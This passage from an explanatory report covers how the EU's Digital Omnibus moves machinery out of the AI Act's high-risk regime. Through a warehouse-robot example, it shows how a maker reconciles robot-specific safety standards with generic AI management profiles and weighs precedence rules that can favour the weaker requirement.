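Nobody seems to have measured the savings or the loss of protection. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, according to the Department for the Economy, and its original proposal of November 2025 did not amend the Machinery Regulation. The amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

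Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that Parliament wanted to take all twelve regulated product sectors out of the AI Act. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for industry's position, and France and Italy came to support it, but negotiators agreed to take out only machinery. Caroli calls the result reasonably balanced but warns that it adds work for the Commission and already busy standards bodies.

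For the eleven sectors that stay in Section A, the regulation instead requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These acts must limit particular AI Act duties where the sector's own law gives equal or better protection on the same point, provided the AI Act's overall level of protection doesn't fall. For example, medical-device law already requires a surgical robot's maker to have a quality management system, so the Commission might exempt the maker from some of the AI Act's requirements for one.

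### Combining requirements for one robot

A maker facing several sets of requirements can work through them in this order:

1. List every requirement under the hazard or concern that it addresses, whatever document it comes from.
2. Mark which requirements bind the maker, and whether they do so by law, by contract, or because the maker has chosen a standard as its way of complying.
3. Look for a clause that displaces one requirement in favour of another, and check its conditions.
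4. Drop the generic requirement only as far as the domain requirement covers the same risk.
5. Where no clause applies, meet both. If they set different levels for the same thing, meet the stricter one.
6. Record each dropped requirement, the clause that allowed it, and the event that would bring the requirement back.

Suppose the maker sells the warehouse robot, whose person detector keeps learning in use, in France in autumn 2027. The customer's contract requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a risk file that follows the NIST framework.

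The maker must comply with the Machinery Regulation by law and with the two generic profiles by contract. The regulation requires a notified body to assess the detector. The maker has also chosen to follow ISO 10218-2, which is voluntary. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply because machinery is now in Section B of Annex I, and the requirements that will replace them may not be in force yet.

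The maker finds two relevant displacement clauses. One gives ISO 10218-2 precedence over ISO 13849-1, and the other removes the AI Act's duties. Neither affects the contract, so the maker cannot drop a customer requirement just because a robot standard covers the same subject.

| Hazard or concern | Robot standard | Generic profiles in the contract | What the maker does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
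| The arm hits a worker | Protective stop at PL d | Measure the risk and decide how much to accept | Enters PL d in the risk file as the limit |
| A worker needs to halt the robot | Emergency stop at PL c | Define who oversees the system | Fits the button, and trains the shift leader to supervise |
| Too few kneeling people in the training data | No requirement | Check and document data quality | Follows the generic profile in full |
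| An intruder raises the speed limit | Cybersecurity where it affects safety | Keep the AI system secure | Protects the safety settings, and also the training data |
| Cameras film workers all day | No requirement | Assess the effects on people | Follows the generic profile in full |

The robot standard supplies the number in the first row, where the generic profiles have none. It has no requirement in two other rows, so a maker that replaced the generic profiles with it entirely would have dropped the only check on whether the detector's data included enough kneeling workers.

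The maker's record might contain an entry such as "AI Act data requirements not applied, because machinery is in Section B; reopen when the Commission adopts its delegated act, and no later than 2 August 2028". An assessor can check such an entry in a few minutes. If a requirement is missing from the design and the record contains no reason, the assessor should ask about it first.

The maker and the customer can also write their own clause that lets a robot standard replace the generic profile for any hazard where the robot standard is at least as strict. This would save the maker some paperwork without weakening protection against those hazards.

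### When the more specific rule is the weaker one

A more specific standard can be less strict than a general one. For the worker who kneels with his back to the arm, ISO 13849-1 leads to PL e, but ISO 10218-2 has a default of PL d and takes precedence because it is the type C standard. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, following ISO 10218-2 therefore raises the limit on dangerous failures from about one every two years to about five a year.

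Most of the precedence rules contain no safeguard against this.

| Rule | What it displaces | Must the replacement protect people as well? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type C standard over types A and B | The provisions that differ | No |
| Sector standard before IEC 61508 | Whatever the sector standard covers | No |
| Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation | The risks that the more specific EU law covers | No |
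| Nuclear exclusion in Article 2 | The whole regulation, for that machine | No |
| Machinery's move to Section B | Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties | Yes, at a "consistent" level, from August 2028 |
| Limits on AI Act duties in Section A | Particular duties that the Commission names | Yes, equally or better |

There are good reasons to follow a robot-specific rule even where a generic one is stricter. The committee that wrote ISO 10218 knows more about robots than the one that wrote ISO 13849-1, and it set PL d as one part of a standard that also limits speeds and distances. If makers could be held to the strictest rule in any document, they could not rely on a robot standard. But the ISO 10218 committee had a typical application in mind, and a particular warehouse may be more dangerous.

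The maker could raise the stop from the default to PL e after a fuller risk assessment. It could also keep the robot out of any aisle where someone is restocking the bottom shelf, so that kneeling workers are rarely near the arm. ISO 13849-1 would then give PL d, the same as the other standard, provided the maker can show that the robot stays out.

The advice to meet the stricter requirement does not always work, because two requirements can conflict. Suppose the customer's profile requires the robot to cut its power whenever detection is uncertain. That looks stricter than the robot standard, but losing power could make a suction gripper drop its box or a humanoid fall over, so each unnecessary stop could create a new danger. In such cases the maker has to return to the hazard analysis and compare the injuries that each option would cause.

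Correcting a specific rule that is too weak can take years, as the revision of ISO 10218 did. Adding products to Annex I of the Machinery Regulation would bring more learned detectors under the 2028 requirements, but the European Commission is supposed to look at accident data first. In draft minutes from April 2026, it acknowledged shortcomings in those data, and incompatible formats had prevented it from using one of the databases (European Commission, 2026).
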